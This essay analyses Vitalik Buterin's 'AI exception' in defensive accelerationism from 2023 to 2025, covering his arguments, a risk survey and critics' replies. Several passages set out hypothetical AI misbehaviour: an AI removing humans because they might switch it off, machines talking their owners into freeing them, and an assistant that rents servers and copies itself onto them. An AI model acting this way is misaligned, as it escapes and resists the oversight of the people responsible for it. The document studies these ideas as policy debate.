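# How the AI exception in defensive accelerationist writing changed from 2023 to 2025

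## What is defensive accelerationism, and which texts set out its view of AI?

Defensive accelerationism (d/acc) is a programme for speeding up technologies that protect people and spread power, and discouraging those that make attack easier. Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, introduced the name on 27 November 2023 in his essay "My techno-optimism". He spent most of the essay arguing for more technology sooner, but made one large exception for AI. He thought that AI might become a new kind of mind and displace humans as the planet's apex species, and he urged unusual care with it. The AI exception is the claim that advanced AI, unlike most technologies, should not be presumed worth building quickly.

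### The dispute of autumn 2023

Buterin was joining a dispute among technologists. Six weeks earlier, on 16 October, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), in which he praised technology and praised markets as the way to get more of it. He treated worry about progress as an ideology of stagnation. Jones (2023), covering the manifesto for Fortune, noted his hope for a human population of 50 billion or more and quoted his line "We are the apex predator; the lightning works for us." A more hostile article in Fortune (2023) called the 5,000-word text a political-economic tract, written largely to attack Andreessen's ideological opponents, and a sequel to his June essay, "Why AI Will Save the World".

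Andreessen's manifesto gave a famous backer to an existing movement, effective accelerationism (e/acc), which holds that technological progress, including AI, should go as fast as possible. The hosts of In The Clouds, a podcast about d/acc, summarize the e/acc position as the belief that acceleration will solve poverty and illness, and that anyone who wants to slow down is a "doomer".

The people given that label wanted governments or companies to slow or stop AI development because they feared that a capable enough system could kill everyone. Their proposals ranged from licences for AI developers to a single multinational consortium that would build the most advanced systems on everyone's behalf. Many of them had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time.

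In November the quarrel seemed to reach OpenAI, where the non-profit board tried to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and employees threatened to quit en masse. Unchained, a crypto news outlet, attributed the fight broadly to a split between effective altruists and e/acc, and presented Buterin's essay as a response to it. On 1 December, Fortune (2023) instead described the essay as a reply to Andreessen. Fortune's reading fits the text better, since Buterin opens with Andreessen's manifesto and brings in OpenAI as a second case of the same debate. The lesson he took from OpenAI was about how the board acted, not which camp should have won. Five people had made a momentous decision based on secret information and declined to explain it. He saw the same fault in many plans to save the world from AI, which would give a small group opaque power in the hope that it turns out well.

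Buterin agreed with e/acc on many points. For example, he thought that the US drug regulator was far too willing to delay or block treatments, and that its slow approval of Covid tests and vaccines had led to deaths. Besides AI, he disagreed with the movement's enthusiasm for military technology, which seemed to him to depend on the dominant power reliably being on the right side of most conflicts.

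Buterin explained this position with a picture in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and hosts a podcast on global risks. In the accelerationist's picture, a man stands on a single road with a bear behind him and a bright castle ahead, so he only has to run. The pessimist's picture also has a single road, but a dark castle is ahead and the pleasant one is beside or behind the man. Buterin's version keeps the bear but adds a fork in the road, so the man dies if he stands still or takes the wrong branch.

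### What the "d" adds

Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, gives the "d" several meanings in the phrase "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". In practice, he asks whether a technology helps people protect themselves more than it helps others attack them, and whether it spreads control or concentrates it in an elite that decides for everyone else what is true or good.

A technology can pass the first test but fail the second. A medieval castle, for example, is an excellent defence but leaves everyone outside the walls at the mercy of the lord. Buterin's preferred models are Switzerland and Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, where mountains made conquest difficult and communities could largely govern themselves.

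Buterin credits the first test to earlier writers in effective altruism, who argued for differential technology development, meaning that society should speed up protective technologies and hold back dangerous ones so that the safeguard exists before the threat. The second test comes more from his own background in cryptography and blockchains, where engineers try to build systems that work without a trusted centre. Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, saw this mix as the essay's main feature and described it in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023) as a synthesis of ideas that people often think are in tension.

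The case for defence rests on politics as well as on saving lives. When attack is easy, a society has to find and restrain attackers, which takes surveillance, compulsion and someone with the power to use them. Much of that becomes unnecessary if defence is easy. A country that can produce a vaccine quickly has less reason to punish people for spreading a disease, and users with good tools for blocking scams and abuse have less reason to fight over censorship.

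Buterin sorts defensive technology into four fields. Two concern the physical world and differ by scale. The other two concern information and differ by how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is.

- Physical defence covers large-scale protection, above all infrastructure that keeps working in a disaster. His example is Starlink, the satellite internet service that helped to keep Ukraine connected during the war.
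- Biological defence covers protection against disease. Cleaner indoor air, for instance, slows the spread of any airborne pathogen, including one that nobody has identified yet.
- Cyber defence deals with attacks that everyone recognises as attacks, such as a theft from a digital wallet. One tool is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method by which someone can show that they are a citizen of a country without revealing which citizen.
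- Information defence deals with disputed cases, such as misleading claims. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X (formerly Twitter), favours notes that users from across the political spectrum approve, where a simple vote would favour the largest faction.

Buterin admits that the sorting is rough. Nuclear weapons favour attack, for example, but he counts nuclear power as neutral, and some technologies shift between favouring attack and favouring defence over time. He also accepts that "defence" is a loose term for some of the information tools, which mainly help well-meaning people reach agreement. More seriously, none of the four fields, as he described them in 2023, dealt with superintelligent AI. He acknowledged this and discussed the subject separately.

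### The terms of the AI debate

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every field. No such system existed when Buterin wrote in 2023, so his argument about it was a forecast.

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its makers and users did not intend. In the worst case, according to those who worry about misalignment, a superintelligence removes humanity because people are in its way. Misuse means people deliberately using AI to harm or dominate others, for example by designing a pathogen. The two dangers call for different remedies, because an AI that does exactly what its owner wants solves misalignment but makes misuse worse if the owner has bad intentions.

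A related fear is that a few people, firms or states will use AI to gain lasting control over everyone else. This concentration of power can result from misuse, but also from a well-meant safety plan that gives one organisation control of all advanced AI.

Short timelines are forecasts that put human-level AI or superintelligence only a few years away. They matter to d/acc because defences take time to build and install. A well-known example is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others released in April 2025. In it, superhuman AI arrives by 2027, and by 2030 humanity has either reached something like utopia or gone extinct. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) wrote that his own timelines were longer.

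### The texts, in order

- 27 November 2023: "My techno-optimism", an essay of about 10,000 words, in which Buterin coins d/acc and states the AI exception.
- 2024: the interview with 80,000 Hours, in which he defends the essay and lowers his estimate of the chance of a terrible outcome from AI from about 10% to 8 or 9%.
- 5 January 2025: "d/acc: one year later", in which he takes up short timelines and proposes legal liability, with a "soft pause" (a temporary cut in the world's computing power) as the fallback.
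- 10 July 2025: "My response to AI 2027", in which he argues that defensive technology could make it much harder for a superhuman AI to wipe humanity out.
- August 2025: a post on X, the subject of ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin Warns of the Catastrophic Potential of Superintelligent AI* (2025), in which he doubts that humanity is good enough at aligning global values for a superintelligent AI to benefit everyone.
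- 17 December 2025: another post on X, which the site energys reproduces, in which he ranks the ability to cut computing power at a critical moment above a general slowdown.
- 2026: a statement on Ethereum and AI, in which he rejects "work on AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as a goal without a direction, according to an unsigned summary on erdscribe.

Buterin sets out his argument mainly in the two essays of 2023 and January 2025, the interview and the July 2025 response. His later statements are brief or survive mainly in summaries and reposts, so they are better evidence of what he still believed than of why. In a later essay on the spread of technology, he wants governments to "mandate more diffusion" so that no single actor can keep a powerful technology to itself, according to CryptoNewz's *Vitalik Calls for Decentralized Future to Prevent Societal Collapse*.

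### One author, many borrowers

Every text on that list is Buterin's own writing or an account of his words. D/acc writing on AI is therefore mostly his work, and the doctrine usually changes because he has changed his mind.

Buterin thanked several people for comments on the 2023 essay, including Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had warned about superintelligence for years, and Sriram Krishnan, then a partner at Andreessen's firm. The range of commenters may help explain the essay's reception. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours, joked that it might be the only thing that both Andreessen and an account named AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes had ever shared with approval. Buterin's own explanation was that he had taken seriously both the fear that AI would kill everyone and the fear that the effort to prevent this would create a totalitarian world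 government.

Other people have since taken up the label. Judging by their public descriptions, they have adopted the enthusiasm for defence much more clearly than the AI exception. Buterin allowed for this in 2023, when he wrote that d/acc would still make sense if fears about AI turned out to be largely unfounded. A person can therefore accept the programme without having a view on superintelligence.

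According to Buterin, the first major gathering was a one-day event in November 2024 at Devcon, the Ethereum developers' conference. He organised it with Vincent Weisser, another early reader of the essay, and two others. The organisers' outline, *d/acc Discovery Day*, lists seven themes, including pandemic prevention, neurotechnology and "Decentralized AI". It presents AI as another technology to build in a better way. The event also included debate, with the economists Robin Hanson and Eli Dourado joining Buterin for the *d/acc closing panel* (2024).

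Later d/acc events still featured its founder or credited him with the idea. He spoke at a d/acc day at the University of California, Berkeley, alongside Juan Benet of Protocol Labs and the computer scientist Dawn Song. According to Sandbox Labs AI's *Building Responsible Decentralized AI* (2025), he told the audience, "We do not want a world that tries to prevent problems by stagnating." The hosts of the Singapore d/acc Day (2025) and the Buenos Aires d/acc Day (2025) both introduced d/acc as "his vision".

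Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people found start-ups, turned the idea into an investment programme called "def/acc". Participants receive a stipend for 12 weeks while they look for co-founders and ideas. In exchange, the company gets an option to invest $250,000, and it then spends another 12 weeks preparing them to raise money. Its co-founder Matt Clifford, who had co-led the first AI Safety Summit in Britain, called defensive acceleration "one of the most important ideas in the world today" and defined it as "building better defensive technology". His definition includes the first of Buterin's two tests, but it does not mention decentralization or how fast AI itself should advance.

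Buterin had singled out AI as a technology that it might be a mistake to advance, but one journalistic account, in Big Think, comes close to reversing that exception. It recommends d/acc as a framework for a country with little trust in its government, and suggests applying it to AI now so that people can start "safely advancing" the technology without waiting for trust to return.

BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has recorded an audio version of Buterin's *d/acc* as a course reading. Its blurb emphasizes distributing AI's power across society and presents d/acc as a middle path between unchecked acceleration and authoritarian control. The recording includes the part on AI safety, short timelines and regulation, so listeners also hear the AI exception. Assigning the text does not mean that BlueDot endorses it, and the blurb does not address whether to build superintelligence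 more slowly.

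## Why did the 2023 essay treat AI as different from other technology?

Buterin's argument for the AI exception in *My techno-optimism* (2023) comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Most technology deserves a presumption in its favour, because its benefits have far outweighed its harms and delay is costly.
2. AI is a new type of mind, and its intelligence is growing rapidly.
3. It has a serious chance of overtaking human mental faculties, which would make it the planet's new apex species.
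4. A mind that surpassed humans and turned on them could leave no survivors, perhaps not even on Mars.
5. So AI calls for a degree of care that other technologies do not.

### The basis for each premise

Buterin's presumption in favour of technology rests on its record over the last century. He used a chart of life expectancy that shows dips for the world wars, the Spanish flu and China's Great Leap Forward, but much larger gains from better food, sanitation, medicine and infrastructure. He also thought that fear of growth had done damage. The "limits to growth" thesis of the 1970s, which predicted that a growing population and economy would exhaust the Earth's resources, inspired China's one-child policy and forced sterilizations in India. And since sectors depend on each other, he considered it risky to slow down even one of them, including AI, so he made his exception "with a heavy heart".

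Even so, Buterin thought that progress depends on deliberate effort. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels improved because decades of concern about the climate led engineers, companies and governments to work on them. Nielsen added that people have given up or restricted asbestos, CFCs and DDT, and are quite good at doing so even when large profits are at stake. In those cases people acted after they saw the damage, but Buterin feared that with AI nobody would be left to act.

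Buterin treated AI as a new type of mind and compared its arrival with the origin of life, multicellular life surpassing single-celled life, humans surpassing monkeys, and perhaps the Industrial Revolution, when machines overtook human muscle. People who call AI "just another technology" put it in a much larger class, with the printing press, the telephone, contraception and the wheel, all of which upset the existing order and had opponents who turned out to be wrong. The good record of these ordinary inventions is a poor guide to events like those Buterin listed. He told 80,000 Hours that species that replaced weaker ones were often very unkind to them.

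His evidence for the comparison was mostly the trend in AI's abilities. He accepted in the interview that AI had so far been a tool, but said that AI systems kept passing the tests that people proposed as the mark of humanity. He thought they had passed the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, in 2022 or 2023. The apex-species claim requires both growing ability and a mind with aims of its own. The trend is good evidence of the ability but weaker evidence of the aims, since a program could in principle beat people at every test and still do nothing until someone asks.

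By March 2024 he felt that AI had progressed less over the previous year than in the year before, which was one reason he lowered his estimate of the danger. But he still expected superintelligence to arrive eventually, partly because it would be so hard to stop people from building it. In the essay, he wrote that only a world government able to find every small group working on its own graphics chips could prevent it forever.

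Buterin treated AI as different from other catastrophes because it might leave no survivors. Climate change, an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war might kill enormous numbers of people, but he expected islands of civilization to remain and rebuild. A hostile superintelligence could find those islands and kill the people there. Elsewhere in the essay, he recommended self-sufficient settlements on other planets as insurance against a disaster on Earth, but he also said that even Mars may not be safe, so this defence might fail against AI.

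Buterin argued that an AI could have reason to remove people even without hating them. He relied on an idea called instrumental convergence, which is that very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps. Whether a system's goal is to prove theorems or make money, it will do better with more resources and worse if someone switches it off. The Earth is full of resources, and humans are the most likely to switch the system off. One could try to give an AI the goal of loving and protecting humans, but he thought nobody knew how to do so in a way that would hold up in an unexpected situation.

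Buterin called all this a speculative hypothesis and warned readers to be wary of stories with many steps. He took it seriously because the arguments had survived more than a decade of scrutiny, so the danger seemed "worth worrying at least a little bit" about. That modest claim probably fits the evidence, since an argument about a machine that does not exist can survive for a long time simply because nobody can test it.

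### What the survey figure measures

Buterin cited a 2022 survey in which, by his account, machine learning researchers on average saw a 5–10% chance that AI would "literally kill us all". He compared this to a person's chance of dying from a non-biological cause such as an injury.

AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, conducted the survey. According to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the survey ran between June and August 2022 and was sent to researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. Knowing how AI systems work does not make these researchers good at forecasting how those systems will affect society.

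The 5% and the 10% come from two different questions. The median answer was 5% for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It was 10% for the probability that human failure to control AI would cause the same outcome. Grace (2022), writing up the results for AI Impacts, called the second figure "weirdly" higher. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause this outcome, so the second probability should be no higher than the first. Most likely, many answers were rough impressions that shifted with the wording.

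Buterin's summary was also too strong, because the researchers were estimating the chance of either extinction or "severe disempowerment", which could include a future where everybody lives comfortably but permanently under the control of machines. The figure doesn't separate the two, so we can't tell how much of each the respondents had in mind.

Answers also varied widely around the median. On a related question about the long-run effect of advanced AI, the median chance given to an extremely bad outcome was again 5%, the same as in 2016, but 48% of respondents put it at 10% or more.

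AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2023 and 2024. In 2023, half of the respondents again put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 5% or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, which objects to the way the question frames the issue. Before the 2024 results were out, the survey's leader defended its methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, arguing that critics had underestimated how robust it was, partly because the 2022 write-up was so terse. A sound method would make it more believable that many researchers take the danger seriously, but it would not make 5% an accurate forecast.

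Even an accurate estimate of the risk from AI would not settle how careful to be. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin said that a risk of one in 1,000 or less would favour speeding up, because the benefits of AI would far outweigh it, while a risk of one in two would make the current course obviously crazy. He and Buterin both put the risk near 10%, which Wiblin called almost the most inconvenient number possible. Buterin agreed and compared it to Covid, which was bad enough to frighten people but not to unite them.

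At that level, what matters is how much caution would reduce the risk and how much harm it would do. For a population of eight billion, lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives in expectation. But a long delay in medical progress would also cause deaths, as Buterin had stressed in the first part of his essay. He did not estimate the reduction in risk or the harm from delay for AI, so his argument supports taking more care than usual without showing how much more.

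### Living as pets

Buterin also worried that even if superintelligent AI killed nobody, it could leave humans without any important role. He asked people to name a future with superintelligent AI, from fiction or anywhere else, that they would want to live in. By far the most common answer was the Culture, an interstellar civilization in Iain Banks's novels that humans share with superintelligent AIs called Minds. Life there is comfortable and people can live as long as they like, but the Minds run everything. Buterin thought that even the humans who seemed to have important roles were pawns carrying out tasks for a Mind, and he found it very hard to imagine a friendly world with superintelligent AI in which humans were "anything other than pets".

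Buterin expected that an arrangement like the one in Star Trek, where computers take orders from ordinary humans, would collapse for two reasons. First, the human in charge would be far less intelligent than the machine and would know less, so a civilization that let its machines decide would outcompete one that insisted on human control. Second, the machines might persuade humans to free them. He asked readers to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old child. Given enough time to talk, most adults could probably persuade the child to sign a paper setting them free.

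Neither process requires a hostile AI. In one, people give up control because they benefit from doing so, and in the other, a machine could gain its freedom and still treat its former owners well. Making AI benevolent would therefore prevent extinction without removing this worry. A balance of power among many superintelligences would not remove it either, because humans would be just as far behind all of them. Buterin's preferred solution was to build AI as a tool that enhances people and, in the long run, to merge with it.

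Nielsen found the argument about competition plausible but too broad, and offered chess as a counterexample. Chess is very competitive and computers are vastly better at it than people, yet humans still run the game and no computer is about to take over the world championship. The best reply is that the championship admits only humans because spectators want it that way. An army or a company that bans machines has no such protection from a rival that uses them. The worry is therefore strongest where competitors care only about winning, and weaker in sport, art or friendship, where people may want other people to take part. Rules might extend that protection to other areas of life, but only if everyone who matters follows them.

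Nielsen also doubted that humans have as much agency to lose as Buterin supposed, because forces much larger than any individual already dominate people's lives. His example was the researcher who justifies building advanced AI by asking what would happen if China did it first. Nielsen thought this person had already ceded a good deal of agency to something superhuman. This is a fair description of modern life, but companies and states still need staff who can refuse, strike or resign, while a system of superintelligent machines would not depend on anyone's cooperation.

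The argument from novels is weaker. Nielsen remarked that the link between a good story and the truth is poorly understood, since plausible fiction is often false and true things can be hard to write about convincingly. He had in mind idyllic pictures of space stations and future cities, but the same doubt applies when such pictures are missing. If novelists have failed to imagine an attractive life alongside superintelligence, that may only show that such a life is hard to imagine.

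### What the exception permitted

Buterin withdrew the usual presumption from superintelligence, but not from all AI. In the same essay, he was enthusiastic about image editors that let an artist and an AI work on a picture together, and he suggested that AI traders could make prediction markets more useful. He also did not call for a pause, and complained that telling developers "you should just stop" gives them nothing to do.

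He ran nine polls across three platforms, asking whether people would rather see advanced AI delayed by ten years for everyone or monopolized by a single company, government or multinational body with a ten-year head start. A majority chose delay in all nine polls, and by at least two to one in seven. He then came closest to a policy on superintelligence by asking whether agreements to ban research on extremely advanced AI, perhaps with exceptions for biomedical uses, might be more popular than licensing schemes if governments also required the remaining models to be open source.

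He asked this as a question about popularity and did not recommend a ban. The polls could not have justified one anyway. Buterin admitted that each was small, and Nielsen pointed out that people who follow the founder of Ethereum tend to be interested in alternatives to state-run money, so they would probably reject a monopoly.

That left the exception with no means of slowing dangerous AI down beyond urging people to be careful, which they were free to ignore. Buterin named no capability level at which developers should stop, no limit on computing power, no penalty for recklessness and no body to enforce any of these. He probably left these measures out partly because they conflicted with the rest of his programme. A regulator strong enough to stop everyone from building superintelligence would be close to the "minimal AI world government" that he wanted to avoid.

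Nielsen also raised a problem with incentives. Safety is often a public good, which everyone benefits from but few people can charge for, so markets supply too little of it. The makers of the Covid vaccines, for example, captured almost none of the value they created. Buterin hoped developers would choose to build profitable things that also help humanity. Nielsen doubted that an appeal to values would be enough and wanted to know exactly how the market should change. Buterin did not offer specific legal and physical ways of restraining AI until January 2025.

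### The first reception

The early response was warm, both within and beyond the two rival camps in the AI debate. Fortune presented the essay as the latest of Buterin's important treatises on technology and the future. In issue 351 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that he had wrongly assumed Buterin was a typical crypto libertarian who wanted to go as fast as possible. Clark was unsure how likely some of the stranger parts were, such as uploading minds into computers, but he valued the essay because Buterin assumes that people will succeed in building superintelligence and considers what happens next.

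Wiblin said a cynic might think everyone liked the essay because it never chose a side. On this view, Buterin tells enthusiasts that technology is generally good and tells worriers that AI may be an exception, but the hard part is deciding which consideration should drive policy. Buterin replied that the choice involves much more than whether to go faster or slower. He thought he could do more good by influencing what people build, for example by steering those who dream of superintelligence towards connecting brains to computers.

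This is a good answer for an engineer choosing a project, but it is less useful to a government that must decide whether a company may train a more powerful system next month, because that choice really can be between faster and slower. The essay appealed broadly partly because it left that decision open. Buterin even told e/acc readers that d/acc was a "subspecies" of their own movement, only more selective, so they could approve of it without giving anything up.

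### Objections from accelerationists

Where accelerationists did disagree, they disagreed largely about markets. A defender of e/acc, commenting on the LessWrong forum post *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, rejected the charge that the movement would accept an AI that kills everyone. The commenter thought the main difference between the camps was whether one believes that markets naturally align AI with what people want, presumably because customers will not pay for systems that harm them and companies that build such systems will lose business.

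Markets give companies a reason to fix faults that their customers notice, but much less reason to address a danger that falls on everyone, or one that appears only once the system is too powerful to withdraw. Buterin's argument about pets raises a further difficulty, because in it the market rewards firms for handing their decisions to better machines, so competition itself takes control away from people.

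Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who co-founded e/acc under the name Beff Jezos, went further in a February 2024 interview. According to Bankless' *Why e/acc Is Right with Beff Jezos (Guillaume Verdon)* (2024), he argued that people who fear AI are wrong and are taking humanity in the worst possible direction. He and Buterin were still arguing about whether anyone can or should steer AI progress in a16z's debate *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). Verdon answered the fear of domination by arguing that broad acceleration is the best antidote to monopoly, according to a summary by the crypto exchange MEXC.

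Buterin had given his reply in the 80,000 Hours interview, and it depends on how AI power grows. If two AIs both double in power every year, one that starts 10% ahead stays 10% ahead. If more powerful systems also improve at a faster rate, the leader's advantage grows with time. In the worst case, somebody makes a sudden leap, such as finding a much better algorithm, and uses it to find all the other improvements before anyone else. Speeding everyone up preserves a balance only if the AIs grow at the same rate.

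Buterin's experience with Ethereum made him more doubtful. The share of the network running on Prysm, its dominant software, fell from above 70% to below 45%, but only because people deliberately worked to reduce it. Nielsen, who disagreed with him on other points, shared this doubt and noted that information economies are often winner-take-all. Accelerationists therefore need a reason to think that AI won't improve in the runaway way Buterin feared, though none of this proves that it will.

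### Is AI really an exception?

Some critics reject the idea that AI will become a rival species. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, because inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to adopt them are separate processes that move at different speeds. They expect people and organisations to stay in charge, with a growing share of human work consisting of controlling AI. They also consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. If they are right, we can reject the apex-species claim without settling whether AI could cause human extinction.

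The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, responded in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, denying that advanced AI will spread slowly, that there are strict speed limits on its progress, and that control is sufficient without alignment. Buterin's argument can survive even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about adoption, because a dangerous system might act from inside the company that built it, long before hospitals and law firms had learned to use it. The system would only need to be better than people at the things that decide who is in control, not superintelligent in general. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that humans can keep control is a more serious challenge to his argument.

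Nielsen had the opposite concern, that AI might not be the only exception. He worried about "recipes for ruin", technologies that could destroy civilization and would be trivial to make once somebody knew how. If no such recipes exist, he thought d/acc very sensible. If they do, he thought it a good start that leaves out the main problem of how to avoid discovering them. Buterin's best answer is that stronger defences, such as cleaner air and faster vaccines, would prevent some of these technologies from destroying civilization. For any that have no defence, he would have to extend the caution he reserved for AI to other fields.

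A later argument is that the risks of AI are not fundamentally unique. On this view, if machines can eventually replace human labour, they will drive most new inventions and improvements in living standards, so stopping AI would be like stopping electricity in 1880. A person could not then oppose AI and still claim to favour technology in general, because AI would produce nearly all new technology. This counts against a long, general halt, but Buterin had not proposed one. Large benefits are also a reason to avoid extinction, which would lose them permanently, while a delay would only postpone them.

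The argument then compares the replacement of humans by AI to the spread of farming, which destroyed many hunter-gatherer cultures through violence and slavery as well as economic change. Those people lost everything that mattered to them, but humanity went on. On this view, replacement by AI would be a larger event of the same kind, with digital minds continuing after humans. The comparison is a strange source of comfort. Those cultures had every reason to resist, and their loss looks bearable in hindsight because other humans survived. If AI killed everyone, only machines would be left.

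Whether that should matter is a moral question that cannot be settled by the 2022 survey. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Barnett argues that favouring human values over those of AI is largely arbitrary from an impartial point of view. He would see value in satisfying an AI's preferences even if he strongly disagreed with them, and he doubts that humans are kinder by nature than an unaligned AI. Buterin, by contrast, ended his essay by calling humans "the brightest star" because they are the only things known to make an earnest, if imperfect, effort to care about the good. He noted that cats do not give up eating mice on ethical grounds. His reasoning would not rule out valuing an AI that made the same effort, but it gives no reason to welcome one merely because it has preferences and the power to satisfy them.

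## How was AI supposed to remain a tool instead of a rival?

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin asked whether AI was "the next big tool" or "the alternative to man". He believed developers could influence the answer through what they chose to build. He wanted to keep AI dependent on people while it was still fairly weak, then connect people and machines increasingly closely, so that people would be part of any superintelligence that emerged.

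He first described this path in the 2023 essay. In January 2025, Buterin condensed it into three steps and added that it was "far from original to me":

1. Today, developers build AI as tools and avoid highly autonomous agents, meaning systems that pursue a goal for long periods without a person's involvement.
2. Tomorrow, they tighten the feedback between people and AI with virtual reality, myoelectrics (sensors that read electrical signals from muscles) and brain-computer interfaces.
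3. Eventually, superintelligence arrives as "a tightly coupled combination of machines and us".

### From image editors to uploaded minds

The first, fairly ordinary step is for a person to keep correcting the AI's output so that it follows their intentions. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that he drew pictures with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and used it differently depending on what he wanted. One prompt is enough for someone who only wants to dazzle people, but someone who wants a particular picture may need 20 rounds of erasing part of it, asking for a new version of that region and rejecting the result.

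For larger jobs, he pointed in 2023 to the Open Agency Architecture. This proposal would split an AI's work into separate components that make plans, carry them out and interpret information about the world, with feedback from a range of people in between. He thought involving people at each step would make AI safer and more useful. People would have less reason to hand the high-level planning to the AI, so it would have fewer chances to do something they didn't want.

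Human approval keeps AI a tool only if people understand what they are approving. Buterin had argued that an adult could talk an eight-year-old into signing away what they own. A programmer who approves code she can't follow is in much the same position as the child.

He expected the second step to grow out of the first. Developers would spend a couple of years building tools for the keyboard and mouse, then add eye tracking and a bit of brain scanning, and from there move to brain-computer interfaces. These could cut the communication delay between a person and a machine from seconds to milliseconds. They would also make it easier to get a computer's help with gathering facts or carrying out a plan.

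Buterin admitted that the later stages get weird. People might improve their brains through biology, and might finally upload their minds by copying them onto computers. He called uploading the ultimate physical defence because people could protect themselves with backups instead of guarding fragile bodies.

Buterin knew many people worried that the changes might be irreversible, that they might give the powerful a further advantage, and that the devices would read from and write to people's brains. He answered that a security-focused open-source movement should lead the field, and asked whether anyone wanted Microsoft, Google or Huawei to upload their mind. On inequality, he replied that a divide already existed between people who could use ChatGPT and people who couldn't. This comparison is weak, because a person without ChatGPT can still follow what its users are doing and outvote them.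 A person without an implant may be unable to do either against people who think thousands of times faster. His better reply was that all these problems would be worse with superintelligent AIs that had no tie to humans.

In January 2025, he conceded that the merger had seemed disconnected from the rest of d/acc, and tried to show that the same research serves both. For example, cheap, small imaging devices such as those from the company Openwater could help to treat tiny blood clots and could also be used in brain-computer interfaces. The interfaces might count as information defence too, if they let people communicate their thoughts and intentions in much more detail. But he acknowledged that the leading projects in the field, including those working on wrist sensors and eye tracking, were proprietary. He wanted the open-source movement to lead instead, and hoped that better ways of funding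 public goods would make this happen.

### Why tools would not be enough

Buterin expected somebody to build superintelligence eventually, because he thought only a world government could stop every small group from trying. A superintelligence might think a thousand times faster than a person, and he argued that no combination of people using tools with their hands could compete with it. People and computers would therefore have to cooperate much more closely than better software alone would allow.

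This is a strong argument that tools are only a temporary solution. It is a weaker argument for merging, because the need to merge with machines doesn't make merging possible. People would have to merge before an independent superintelligence became too strong to resist. They would then have to remain a match for every independent AI that came later, because if nobody can stop a small group from building superintelligence now, nobody will be able to stop one from building a separate superintelligence after other people have merged.

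Humans could instead rely on friendly AIs to protect them from hostile ones. Buterin rejected this as a final outcome because it would leave humans as pets, even if they were safe. He wanted humans to merge with AI to preserve their agency as well as to survive, so a reader who would happily live under benevolent machines has less reason to accept the third step.

### Drawing the line more precisely

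Buterin spent the winter of 2024–25 looking for more precise terms than "highly autonomous". In December 2024, with OpenAI's latest products in the news, he posted a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) on X. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik* and Coinlive both carry translations of it. By his definition, an AI would count as AGI if, given a robot body, it could carry on civilization by itself after all humans suddenly vanished. Buterin admitted that this was very hard to measure, but he thought it captured the difference many people sense between familiar AI, a tool that needs people to keep giving it instructions, and AGI, which could keep itself going without them.

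In the same post, Buterin defined superintelligence as the point at which a person in the loop adds nothing to the work. He said board games had reached that point only in the past decade. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but for years afterwards a strong player working with a computer could still play better than the computer alone. His definition is narrower than the usual one, because people can stop being useful in one job at a time. He wrote that superintelligence scared him, and that even AGI scared him because of the obvious risk of losing control.

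In his essay of 5 January 2025, Buterin argued that making users legally liable for harm would push developers towards "mecha suits for the human mind". In science fiction, a mecha suit is a large robot that a pilot wears or sits inside. AI of this kind would consistently follow its user's intentions, so it should not cause a catastrophe unless the user wanted one. Buterin contrasted it with self-sustaining intelligent life, which could do something that nobody had asked for.

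On 10 January, Buterin drew the same contrast in a post on X. According to CryptoSlate's *Vitalik Buterin warns we need decentralized defenses to handle AI risks*, he wrote that AI done wrong creates "independent self-replicating intelligent life" and risks permanent human disempowerment, while the suits could lead to a flourishing, superintelligent human civilization. He also discussed the word "agent", which developers were using for two very different things. Coinlive reports that he was worried about AI that makes complex plans and acts on them over several days without human intervention. He thought the word more often meant a chatbot that replaces menus and buttons for operating a computer, which he welcomed.

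The January essay also describes an open market of AIs as "the engine" and humans as "the steering wheel". Buterin was writing about deep funding, his method for dividing money among open-source projects. Jurors decide which of two projects contributed more to a third, and by how much. He preferred these small questions because people answer large ones badly. In one study, people offered roughly $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000 or 200,000.

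The jurors have far too many pairs to judge them all, so each gets a small random sample. Anyone can enter an AI model that fills in all the comparisons, and the final answer is the weighted sum of models that best matches the jurors' answers. People therefore steer the process without checking every result, whereas the pilot of the mecha suit is involved in each movement.

### A coding assistant with longer and longer tasks

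A programmer's AI assistant shows how far these standards agree. Suppose that she gives it steadily longer tasks.

| What the assistant does | Is it a mecha suit? | Could it carry on civilization alone? | Who steers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes the line she is typing | Yes, she accepts or rejects each suggestion | No | The programmer |
| Builds a feature in an hour, then waits for her review | Yes, but she corrects it less often | No | The programmer, if she understands the code |
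| Takes a goal on Monday and delivers a product on Friday | No, it plans for days without her | No | She chooses the goal and judges the product, but may miss the decisions in between |
| Runs the product for months, renting its own servers and copying itself onto them | No | Not unless it can also run power stations and chip factories | Possibly nobody |

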